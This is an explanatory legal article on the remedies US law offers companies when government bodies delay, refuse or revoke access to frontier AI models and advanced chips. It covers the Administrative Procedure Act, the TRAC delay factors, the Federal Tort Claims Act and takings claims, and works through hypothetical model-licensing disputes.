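# Legal remedies when access to frontier AI models or compute is delayed, refused or shut off

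## Who controls access to frontier AI, and what a remedy is

A legal remedy is what a court can give someone another party has treated unlawfully: an order to act, an order to stop, a ruling that cancels a decision, or money. For companies that build or use frontier AI (the most capable current models and the computing power behind them), the other party is increasingly a government. Governments decide who may buy the most advanced chips. In 2026 the US government also began to decide who could use particular models, and it asked at least one developer to hold back a new model. Here, "gatekeeper" means any body whose permission a company needs for chips, computing power or a model, or that can order access ended.

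If whoever controls access refuses a company or never answers, the company's remedies depend mostly on law older than AI. The central US statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets out how federal agencies must act and lets people they harm go to court. In judicial review, the court examines whether the agency acted lawfully, not whether it made a good choice. A judge will not decide whether selling chips to China is good policy, but may well rule that the Commerce Department had no power to block a particular sale or skipped a required step.

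### Three gates

Training or running a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the best ones. Sellers need an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to ship them to certain countries. The US government first imposed these controls on China in October 2022 and has rewritten them often since. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An interim rule of November 16, which the Investing News Network described in *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026), added a licence requirement for five more countries. It also extended the controls to some rented computing power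 by requiring a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips.

Hosted models need a different kind of control, because most users never hold a copy of the model. They send prompts over the internet to the developer's servers. A government can therefore cut off access by writing to the developer, without stopping anything at the border. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026 with an "is-informed letter", a private letter telling one company that it now needs an export licence. The department told the AI company Anthropic to deny two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published soon afterwards by the *Harvard Law Review*, considers whether anything is exported when a person abroad sends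 a prompt and reads the reply.

A government can also get involved before a model's public release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The section on the framework expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

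People disagree about how voluntary this is. The advocacy group ARI points out in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that the administration asked OpenAI in June to withhold its GPT-5.6 model temporarily, and calls the outcome a de facto licensing scheme. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Officials reportedly finalised the framework in August and kept it from the public. Whether it is treated as voluntary matters legally because a company that goes along with a request has no order to challenge in court.

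### Borrowed powers

As of December 2026, the United States has no general statute that requires a licence to build, release or sell access to a frontier model. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Pending bills include one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the next Congress to press for more legislation but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

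Officials therefore borrow powers from other areas of law, mainly export law, which Congress last overhauled in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Procurement law lets agencies exclude a supplier through a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that the supplier's product endangers government systems. Anthropic went to court over such designations in 2026.

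The US government has mostly not used emergency law to control AI models. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President wide control over dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Congress barred the Act's use against "informational materials", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the Act an even weaker legal basis than export law for an order like the one in June.

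An agency that applies an old statute to something new has to show that Congress gave it that power, so a claimant can argue that Congress did not. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it novel for Commerce to treat an AI model as an item under export rules. But the old statute's own limits on lawsuits also apply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted Congress to set a process for doing so.

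### What a court can order

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), now sections 702 to 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, sets out most of what a court can do to a federal agency. A court must set aside agency action that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's statutory authority or procedurally defective. This remedy, called *vacatur*, cancels the decision but normally leaves the agency free to make a new one, so a chip seller who wins usually gets its licence application reconsidered rather than granted.

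Courts must compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Mandamus, an older order, has much the same effect: it directs an official to perform a duty. In both cases, the judge can normally require a decision but cannot dictate what it is.

Lawsuits take months or years, so temporary orders matter a great deal. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action, or preserve the claimant's existing position, as far as necessary to prevent "irreparable injury", meaning harm that a later win could not undo. A preliminary injunction is a similar remedy that orders someone to do something, or to stop doing it, while the case is pending.

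Money is much harder to get than an order cancelling the government's action. Under the rule of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. Congress gave a broad consent in 1976, in section 702 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, but only for claims "seeking relief other than money damages". The Department of Justice, in *Effect of Declaratory Judgment Act and Administrative Procedure Act*, calls this a partial waiver. If an unlawful order keeps a product off the market for six months, the company can persuade a court to cancel the order but can't recover its lost sales under this statute. Claims for compensation have to go through other statutes or the Constitution. Claimants seeking a temporary order can, however, argue that their lost sales are irreparable because nobody will ever repay them.

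Before any of this, the claimant normally needs a final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal effect. Under Section 704, challenges to preliminary steps must wait for that decision. A phone call from an official or a prolonged inquiry may never become a final action.

The weight a court gives to an agency's own view, known as deference, depends on the question. The APA leaves little room for deference on the meaning of statutes, since section 706 instructs the court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Supreme Court relied on that instruction in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) when it ended the forty-year-old practice of accepting any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. Agencies have more latitude on facts and predictions, because the court asks only whether the judgment was arbitrary or lacked support, and judges tend to be more cautious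 still about national security. A claimant's chances in a dispute over a model therefore depend a good deal on which kind of question they can put before the court. Whether answering a prompt is an "export" is a question of law, but a court will usually hesitate to overrule officials on whether a particular way around a model's safeguards makes it dangerous.

Very little of this applies to export controls. In section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted functions under the export control statute from the APA's sections on procedure and judicial review, with narrow exceptions. An exporter therefore loses the section 706 grounds for challenging an agency's action, the court order requiring the agency to decide, and the APA's temporary relief. The exporter can still bring constitutional claims and seek *ultra vires* review, a narrow check on whether an official acted wholly outside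 legal authority, which is available even where a statute bars ordinary review. These limits on review are awkward because the US government has used its power most forcefully over chips and hosted models, in both cases under the statute that leaves judges the least to review.

### Five things a gatekeeper can do

The definitions in the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA), reproduced by the National Archives, cover several ways an agency can hurt a company. "Licensing" includes denying or revoking a licence, or attaching conditions to it. "Agency action" includes a failure to act. A "sanction" includes a prohibition or any other compulsory measure, which is broad enough to cover a shutdown order.

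Refusal is the familiar case. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, got clearance for 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. A refusal is at least a decision, so the applicant can ask for the reasons, challenge them, and try to have a court cancel the decision and send it back.

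An applicant who is still waiting has no decision for a court to cancel. A court order can help by forcing a decision, though that decision may well be a refusal. Business Today reports that export applications piled up after Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers. Courts can do even less when a company chooses to hold back its own sales. Since the November rule, Nvidia has put some orders from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia on hold, reportedly until the administration explains how to get a licence.

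A seller challenging a condition on its licence still wants to keep the licence. The January rule, for example, allows H200 sales to China only if the US government receives 25% of the revenue. If a court cancelled the whole licence, the seller could no longer make those sales. The seller therefore needs a ruling that removes the payment requirement but leaves the permission in place, and the government will argue that it would never have granted the permission without the payment. To recover money already paid, the seller would also have to litigate whether a refund counts as "money damages".

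If Congress did create a licence for frontier models and the agency withdrew one, the developer would lose something its staff and customers relied on, and the APA would give it more protection than an applicant has. Section 558 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the agency to give written notice of the facts behind the withdrawal, and a chance to correct the problem, before it begins proceedings. But the exceptions are wide, covering wilful misconduct and cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An agency worried about a dangerous model would surely invoke the safety exception, and the dispute would then be over whether it had good grounds to do so. The natural remedy is a temporary order restoring the licence while the agency redoes the withdrawal properly.

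A company facing a shutdown may have time to win only a temporary court order. The June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing access. Commerce relaxed part of the order two weeks later, and few courts reach a final judgment that quickly. A gatekeeper that lifts its order before the judge rules may also make the case moot, because a court can't decide a dispute that no longer exists.

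### Who can sue

The usual claimants are the developer, the chip seller, the customer and the foreign user. Section 702 lets a person sue if they are "suffering legal wrong because of agency action" or are adversely affected by it within the meaning of a relevant statute. The developer fits that wording best because the order names it and it bears the cost of complying. It may also be able to add constitutional claims about fair procedure or speech. But it has the strongest reason not to sue, since it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. On the day of the June letter, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

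A chip seller is usually applying for permission it has never had, so it cannot easily argue that the government took something away. It also faces the export exemption at every stage.

A customer that challenges an order addressed to someone else has to explain why it has the right to do so. Within days of the June letter, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. A customer may also have a claim against the provider under their contract, but the provider will reply that it was obeying the government.

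Foreign users are the worst placed to get a remedy. The APA's definition of a "person" has no citizenship test, so nationality alone does not bar anyone from an ordinary APA case. But US courts have generally not extended constitutional rights to foreigners outside the country, and constitutional claims are much of what remains available in export cases. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the chip licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so opening an office elsewhere does not avoid it. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group needs the same licence as the group in China.

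A foreign buyer can end up with no chips even if its supplier gets the licence. The Commerce Department approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent, another Chinese technology group, had asked for. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China, including approved ones, and an order against the Commerce Department would not restart them.

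## Court orders against agencies that refuse or delay (1946 to 2004)

Chip exporters mostly cannot sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but nearly everyone else who needs a federal licence can. Decades of lawsuits by drug makers, telephone companies and visa applicants show how much the Act helps when an agency refuses or delays. If Congress ever created a licence for frontier models, the same rules would apply unless Congress wrote others. Earlier cases about generic drugs and phone bills are therefore the starting point for predicting how a court would treat a delayed model licence.

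### Challenging a refusal

In 1976 Congress waived the federal government's immunity from suits that don't ask for money. The waiver, in section 702 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, covers an official who "acted or failed to act", so an applicant can sue over silence as well as refusal. Any injunction must identify, by name or title, the officer personally responsible for obeying it. The waiver doesn't apply if another statute that permits suits against the government forbids the order the claimant wants.

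The refusal must also be final. A letter denying a model licence meets the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), because it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A staff email predicting a denial does not, and a request for another round of safety tests probably doesn't either, however long the tests take. After a denial, the applicant can normally go straight to court, because section 704 requires an internal appeal first only if the agency's rules demand one and suspend the decision during the appeal.

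Section 706(2) gives six grounds for setting a decision aside, and four of them would matter for a model licence. An agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores the developer's test results, or if it licenses one model and refuses a nearly identical rival without explaining the difference. It exceeds its authority if it refuses for a reason Congress did not allow, such as protecting a competitor's market share. Punishing a developer for its political views would violate the Constitution, and skipping a consultation the statute requires would be a procedural error. The other two grounds concern formal hearings and the unusual cases in which the court finds the facts afresh.

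The judge relies on the record the agency had in front of it. A developer therefore needs to submit its best evidence while the application is still open, because the judge usually won't consider later test results. The judge must also take account of "prejudicial error", so a mistake that made no difference to the outcome won't win the developer the case.

In *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion* (1985), a dispute over a nuclear reactor's licence, the Supreme Court said that when an agency's reasons do not support its decision, the court should normally send the matter back for more investigation or explanation. An applicant who wins in court therefore usually gets only a fresh decision. A judge will order the agency to grant the licence only in the rare case where the law allows no other outcome. The APA sets no time limit for the new decision, so a model that was new when the developer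 applied could be out of date by the time the agency decides again.

Courts sometimes leave a faulty decision in force while the agency repairs it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of the cases against agencies, decides whether to do this by weighing how serious the flaw is against how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), it cancelled a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule that capped any one cable company at 30% of the country's subscribers, but the judges split over the reasoning on remedy, and Judge Randolph wrote separately on that part while joining the rest of the opinion. The choice of remedy matters little to an applicant, because cancelling a refusal only returns the application to the agency, but it matters a lot to a developer whose licence the agency has revoked, because an unlawful revocation could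 keep its model offline while officials rewrite their reasons.

### Licences a company already holds

Section 558(c), which the National Archives reproduce in full, gives a licence holder notice of a revocation and a chance to put things right. It also keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency makes a final decision on renewal, provided the holder applied on time and with the right paperwork. A developer with a one-year licence to run a hosted model could therefore keep serving customers through a slow renewal, but it could not use the rule for its next model, which would have no existing licence to extend.

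OpenJurist's *5 U.S.C. § 558* lists 210 decisions in which courts have applied section 558. In the latest one listed, from December 2024, the court rejected a challenge by the American arm of China Unicom, a Chinese state-owned telephone company, after the FCC cited national security in revoking its authority to operate.

For new applicants, section 558(c) requires only a decision "within a reasonable time". Section 555(b) applies the same standard to agency business in general, and section 706(1) requires courts to compel action "unreasonably delayed". None sets a number of days, so judges had to work out what counts as too long.

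### The six factors

The test courts settled on for agency delay comes from a dispute about phone bills. The FCC had effectively capped AT&T's 1978 profits on long-distance service at 10%. AT&T earned between 9.89% and 10.22%, depending on the method of calculation. In July 1979 consumer groups asked the FCC to decide whether customers were owed a refund. The agency collected comments until the end of that year, then took no action for almost five years, though it twice told a congressman that a staff recommendation was on its way. It had also left undecided for nearly two years whether phone customers had wrongly helped pay for equipment that an AT&T subsidiary spent about $500 million developing.

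The groups asked for mandamus. In the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually shortened to *TRAC*, Judge Harry Edwards drew six considerations out of the court's earlier delay cases:

1. A "rule of reason" must govern the time an agency takes.
2. If Congress has set a timetable, or otherwise shown how fast it expects the agency to move, that may give the rule of reason its content.
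3. Delays that might be reasonable in economic regulation are less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake.
4. The court should consider how speeding up one matter would affect the agency's competing or more important work.
5. The court should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency did anything improper.

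Edwards conceded that the standard was "hardly ironclad" and sometimes vague, and he did not say how to weigh its factors. After the groups sued, the FCC promised to settle the refund question by November 30, 1984 and the equipment question by June 28, 1985, so the judges saw no need to decide whether the delay was "so egregious as to warrant mandamus". Because the agency had already missed its own deadlines, however, they kept the case open, ordered the FCC to set firm dates within 30 days, and required a progress report every 60 days after that. They also doubted that the equipment question needed until June and told the FCC to explain the timing. This kind of supervision is a fairly good result for an applicant.

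*TRAC* also held that if Congress sends an agency's final decisions directly to an appeals court, as it does with the FCC's, complaints about delay must go there too. Other delay claims start in a district court. When the drafters of a model-licensing law choose which court reviews final decisions, they will also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which court hears complaints about delay.

A court can supervise one late case more easily than a whole programme. Earlier in 1984, in *Heckler v. Day*, the Supreme Court struck down an order that set deadlines for all disability-benefit reconsiderations in Vermont, because Congress had chosen not to impose any. Edwards distinguished *Day* because the *TRAC* order dealt with individual claims. An association of AI developers seeking a 60-day limit on every application would face the same objection.

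### Missed deadlines and vague duties

Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, seems to have had a much stronger case than the phone customers. Congress had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days to rule on a generic drug application, and Barr estimated that the agency took 336 days on average. Barr asked the D.C. Circuit (1991) to order the FDA to promptly approve or reject 23 of Barr's applications.

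The judges agreed that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to order faster reviews of Barr's applications to sell generic drugs (ANDAs). They wrote that this was "not an appropriate case for equitable relief", according to Citeline's *Barr's attempt to force faster ANDA reviews denied by appellate court*. An order would have moved Barr to the front of the queue and pushed every other company back, with no net gain. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects Plea on Generic Drugs* summarised the ruling as leaving the solution to the agency and Congress.

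The result is uncomfortable because a longer backlog gives the agency a better excuse, even when Congress has set a specific deadline. The judges had a point, though, that a court cannot hire more drug reviewers. Their reasoning also works only where there is a real queue. If an agency has only five applications, or has set one company's file aside while it processes the others, an order to decide would not delay any applicant who was ahead.

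*Barr* also does not bind courts elsewhere in the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* found that courts generally compel prompt action when an agency misses a statutory deadline, and that some courts think they must, so they never weigh the six factors. A developer's choice of court could therefore decide a case against a late agency.

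In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited claims under section 706(1) to cases where an agency failed to take a "discrete" action that the law required. Environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to do more to protect about 2 million acres of potential wilderness in Utah from off-road vehicles. As ELR's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) explains, they lost because Congress had required the Bureau to keep such land fit for preservation but had not said how. Their claim based on the Bureau's land-use plan failed too, because the Court didn't read the plan as a binding commitment.

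Justice Scalia warned of "pervasive oversight by federal courts over the manner and pace of agency compliance", as quoted in Government Executive's *Justices limit courts' role in forcing agencies to act* (2004). He also confirmed that a court can make an agency meet a deadline without dictating its decision.

A ruling on a licence application is clearly a discrete agency action, so an applicant easily passes this test. Other complaints would fail it. For example, if Congress told the Commerce Department to "promote access to computing power for researchers" and the department did little, a university could not get a court to enforce the instruction. A developer also could not force an agency to publish guidance on what a safe model looks like, unless a statute required the guidance.

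### The delay test in 2025 and 2026

Applicants who sue over delay still mostly lose. In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a suit by Alaa Dib, who had waited almost two years for a visa to marry his American fiancée. The judge called the delay "undoubtedly frustrating" but not unreasonable enough for relief. A man in Sweden who had waited more than two years for a visitor's visa also lost.

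Courts also apply the factors outside visa cases. In *Windsor v. Collins* (2026), a veteran appealed to the Federal Circuit after a lower court weighed them and declined to order a faster decision, though it sympathized with his frustration. The D.C. Circuit also refused in 2026 to make the FCC rule on requests by the television company DIRECTV and others to review a staff decision from March of that year. It repeated that a delay must be "egregious" to justify the writ.

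Visa applicants face enormous queues, and judges are wary of interfering with consulates, so a claimant seeking a licence with a few dozen applicants may have better prospects than these cases suggest. Some claimants do win. The D.C. Circuit (2020) granted a writ over air tours in national parks after the responsible agencies had gone about two decades without finishing the management plans that Congress wanted, which is much longer than any AI developer could wait. The judges drew on earlier rulings that time is the most important of the six factors and that an agency without a rigid deadline still cannot wait forever, according to Midpage's *In re Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility* (2020), a summary of the case.

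A policy of not deciding applications may be easier to challenge than slow processing. In *Doe v. Trump* (2026), immigrants challenged an "adjudicative hold", a policy of not deciding certain applications, as unlawful and arbitrary. The government replied that the policy was not final action and was within its discretion. In April a federal judge in Massachusetts partly granted the immigrants' request for a preliminary injunction. Applicants who can show that officials chose not to decide can challenge that choice under section 706(2), like any other decision, and the six factors matter much less.

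Suing can also work without a favorable ruling. Baoming Chen applied for an immigration waiver in April 2021 and sued in February 2023. The district court dismissed his case in June 2024, largely because the agency said it took applications in order and a ruling for Chen would only move him up the line. Chen appealed on a Friday, and the agency approved his application the following Monday. The appeals court then held the case moot and threw out the lower court's judgment.

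Chen's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case anyway. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), by Tutt, Callahan and colleagues, argues that agencies can avoid any binding ruling on delay by acting just before an appeals court reaches the question. In March, Solicitor General D. John Sauer filed a *Waiver* (2026) of the government's right to respond unless the Court asked for a response.

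The petition also challenges the six factors themselves. *TRAC* was a request for mandamus, an exceptional order, which is why Edwards wrote of "egregious" delay. The APA uses the word "unreasonably", and the lawyers think Congress deliberately chose this lower standard. They also point out that courts measure a delay against the agency's usual pace and count its backlog as a competing priority, so the more an agency delays overall, the harder it is to show that any one delay is unlawful.

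Others share the first complaint. In *Asghari v. Rubio*, a visa case, the Cato Institute urged the Ninth Circuit to apply the text of the APA instead of a mandamus test. Gavoor and Platt argue in the *Administrative Law Review* (2025) that courts have wrongly merged the two remedies. They call the factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and want courts to look more closely at how the agency operates and at the deadlines Congress has set.

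The critics seem right about the wording. It's less clear that a lower bar would have helped Barr, because ordering the agency to decide one application still takes reviewers away from the others. Chen's lawyers want courts to decide first whether a delay was unlawful and to consider the queue only when choosing the remedy. That would at least produce rulings on what counts as too long, though an applicant could win one and keep the same place in the queue.

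### A model licence, 30 days late

Suppose Congress has created a licence for frontier models and given a new office 90 days to rule on each application. A developer applied 120 days ago and has heard nothing. The office has 40 applications pending, handles them in order, and takes 150 days on average to rule.

The developer's best argument is that Congress defined a reasonable time in the statute and the office has exceeded it by a third. The office will answer that taking applications in order is itself a "rule of reason", an argument that succeeded against Chen. It will add that a 30-day overrun is small compared with the FDA's average overrun of 156 days in *Barr*.

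The harm from the delay is commercial. The developer loses sales and cannot recover the loss from the government, and rivals may use the time to catch up. Courts tolerate that sort of loss more readily than a threat to health. A developer whose model helps hospitals read scans could argue that patients are waiting too, but the office can also argue from health, since its job is to keep dangerous models off the market. The developer doesn't need to prove bad faith, but it should look for signs of it, because evidence that officials had singled it out would undermine any claim that they were only working through a backlog.

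The outcome probably depends on the developer's place in the queue. If 25 applicants are ahead, a judge who follows *Barr* will most likely refuse an order, because it would achieve little beyond making them wait longer. The developer might still get a decision date, regular reports and continued court supervision, as the phone customers did. Its case is much stronger if the office has already decided later applications, or if the developer is next in line and its file is complete.

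In a court that treats statutory deadlines as binding, the developer should win on the missed deadline alone. The judge would order the office to decide by a set date, perhaps within 30 days. The office could still refuse, and officials who feel rushed about a risky model may well do so, so a developer with weak safety evidence could regret suing. Congress could avoid this problem with a deemed approval rule, which treats an application as granted once the deadline passes, but models would then be licensed before anyone had finished checking them.

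If the statute had no 90-day deadline, the developer could still sue, because section 558(c) requires a decision on a licence application within a reasonable time, and a decision on one application is discrete enough for the Supreme Court's 2004 test. But the only benchmark left would be the office's own average of 150 days, and the developer has waited only 120. In an earlier phone-rate case, which Edwards quoted in *TRAC*, the D.C. Circuit took a reasonable time to mean "months, occasionally a year or two", and found four years too long. Judges in 2026 have dismissed suits after waits of about two years, so a claim at 120 days would almost certainly fail, and the developer might have to wait several more years before it had a good claim.

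## Suing a regulator for money (1946 to 2022)

To recover sales lost to an unlawful order, a company has to sue under a law other than the APA. The main options are the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 and the Constitution's rule against taking property without compensation. The company could also try suing the officials personally.

Suppose Congress has created an office that licenses frontier models. The office decides from a safety test that one model is dangerous and orders the developer to take it offline. The model stays down for 18 days and the developer loses $50 million, nearly all of it in subscriptions, usage fees and refunds. A court later rules the order unlawful because the office never held the hearing that the statute required first. The developer will probably still recover nothing, even though it has proved that officials broke the law and knows how much it lost.

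### No private person can shut down a model

Before 1946, people injured by a careless federal employee usually had to ask Congress for payment, and Congress reviewed and approved such claims itself (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, they can instead sue the United States over a "negligent or wrongful" act by an employee doing government work, if a private person would be liable for the same act under the law of the place where it happened. The claimant must first file with the agency and give it six months to respond. Congress mostly had traffic accidents in mind when it passed the Act.

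The private-person test is easy to apply to a traffic accident, since private drivers cause them too, but not to a shutdown order, which no private person has the power to issue.

The closest precedent is a dispute over children's pyjamas. To meet federal fire-safety standards in the 1970s, manufacturers bought fabric treated with Tris, a flame retardant. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris in children's clothing as a cancer risk and made the manufacturers buy back their stock from shops. A court declared the ban void because the Commission had not given notice or heard from the companies affected. Several manufacturers sued for about $30 million. Like the invented developer, they already had a ruling that the agency had skipped required steps.

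They lost anyway, in the D.C. Circuit's *Jayvee Brand, Inc. v. United States of America* (1983). Judge Robert Bork reasoned that only governments make rules and decide cases the way agencies do, so the private-person test failed. He also thought that banning Tris was a policy choice, and that making it by the wrong procedure was an abuse of discretion, for which the Act bars suits. Bork admitted that the Act's wording did not force either conclusion. He relied on what Congress seemed to want, citing committee reports from the 1940s that rejected using damages suits to test a regulation's legality. He also found it absurd for the tort law of an agency's home city to govern its procedures.

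A federal trial court in New York rejected a $700 million suit over a ban on foam insulation for a similar reason, according to the appeal in *C.P. Chemical Company Inc. v. United States*.

The developer has one decent reply, which is that the Tris ban applied to a whole industry, while the shutdown order named a single company. In a 1975 case, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let a contractor go ahead with a suit against the Postal Service for cutting it off without the notice and hearing that postal rules required. The judges left the trial court to decide whether local law made that a wrong. Bork distinguished the case, saying that choosing a contractor is very different from legislating. But his list of things no private person can do included court-like decisions about particular parties, and a shutdown order looks much more like one of those than like a decision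 not to renew a contract.

### Mandatory steps and policy choices

Even a claim that passes the private-person test can fail under one of the Act's exceptions, listed in 28 U.S.C. § 2680. The most important covers any "discretionary function or duty", even when the official abused the discretion. The same paragraph bars claims over the acts of employees who take due care in carrying out a regulation, even if the regulation turns out to be invalid. If the office had shut the model down under a regulation that Congress never authorised, the government could argue that its staff had followed the regulation with due care.

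The exception's wording is vague, as Cass (1987) told the Administrative Conference, a federal body that studies agency procedure. The Supreme Court supplied a clearer test the next year in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral polio vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the safety data that the law required, and had knowingly released a batch that did not meet the standards.

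The Court held that the exception applies only if the employee had a choice and the choice was the kind that rests on public policy. It doesn't apply if a statute, regulation or policy dictates what to do. The officials had to collect the data before issuing a licence, so the family could sue over the alleged failure to do so. A claim that officials had examined the vaccine and wrongly concluded that it met the standards was harder, because it depended on whether applying those standards involved policy judgment. The justices sent that question back to the trial court. They unanimously rejected the government's argument that everything a regulator does is immune.

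This helps the developer, because its statute also made a step compulsory. Bork's view that skipping a mandatory procedure counts as an abuse of discretion looks weaker after *Berkovitz*. But the government will say that the shutdown, rather than the missing hearing, cost the developer $50 million, and that whether to shut down a risky model is a policy choice. The private-person test also remains a problem. The government had stopped contesting that point in *Berkovitz*, so the Court never had to describe a private equivalent of a vaccine regulator. The Court also repeated the committee's statement that damages suits should not test the legality of regulations.

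The Court made it harder for claimants to win in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). Thomas Gaubert was the chairman and largest shareholder of a Texas savings bank. Federal regulators persuaded him to step aside and pledge $25 million in property as security, and later threatened to close the bank unless its directors resigned. They then advised the new managers on hiring, lawsuits and salary disputes. The bank failed, and Gaubert sued for $100 million, alleging negligence.

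Gaubert lost because no rule dictated how the regulators should supervise a bank. When the law gives an official a choice, the Court said, judges must presume that the official's decisions rest on policy. The test is whether a decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", whatever the official's actual motives. A regulator who crashes a car on the way to a meeting gets no protection, because driving decisions have nothing to do with regulatory policy. The regulators had used persuasion rather than formal orders, but that made no difference, so an AI developer that holds back a model at officials' request would have the same difficulty as Gaubert.

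### A bad test and a lost contract

The developer might prefer to sue over the safety test. Suppose the office's evaluators misread their logs, and the model had refused the dangerous requests. Reading a log correctly doesn't seem like a policy choice.

Chilean fruit growers made this argument after a cyanide scare in March 1989. An anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that someone was putting cyanide in fruit bound for the United States. Inspectors found two punctured grapes, and an FDA laboratory in Philadelphia reported cyanide in them. A second laboratory could not confirm it, but the FDA's commissioner barred Chilean fruit anyway and had shops clear it from their shelves. He lifted the ban four days later, but the growers, shippers and importers claimed losses of more than $210 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1995).

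The growers said technicians had used up both grapes, leaving nothing to retest, and had not kept proper records. They first had to file 2,400 separate claims with the FDA, which took the full six months and denied them all, according to a critical account, *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay*. The growers lost *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America* (1995) in the Third Circuit by seven votes to six. The majority held that the commissioner's decision had caused the losses, regardless of any laboratory errors. He had conflicting test results, and choosing whether to act or wait for more tests was a policy decision.

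The courts took the growers' allegations as true and never decided whether the technicians had been careless. *Food Tampering* (1990), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, concluded that the FDA had used proper, widely accepted methods and protected the samples from mishandling. The close vote offers the invented developer some hope, particularly if the office's own rules require a shutdown whenever a model fails the test. The official would then have no judgment to exercise, and the six dissenters' reasoning would fit well. Under a more ordinary rule, which lets the official weigh the result, the majority's reasoning covers the case. According to Seaside Farms's Supreme Court petition (2017), the Fourth Circuit also ruled for the FDA in a dispute about how the agency had carried out a decision.

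Another exception bars claims arising out of "interference with contract rights" (statutory text on FindLaw). Almost all of the developer's $50 million is revenue from contracts, and describing the claim as negligence may not avoid the exception. In its petition to the Supreme Court, High Plains Cattle Company (2013) complained that the Tenth Circuit had applied the exception to a negligence claim merely because the company's property rights came from a contract, and argued that the federal appeals courts disagree about how far the exception reaches. A developer in a court that reads it broadly would lose on this ground alone.

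### Did the government take anything?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets owners bring claims of more than $10,000 to a specialised court in Washington, now called the Court of Federal Claims. The owner doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, and the Tort Claims Act's exceptions don't apply, but it is hard to show that the government took property.

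A licence requirement is not by itself a taking of property. In *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes* (1985), a landowner needed a federal permit to fill in wetlands. The Supreme Court explained that the requirement took nothing because the permit might be granted. Even a refusal is a taking only if it leaves the owner without any economically viable use of the property. A developer waiting for its first model licence therefore has almost no takings claim.

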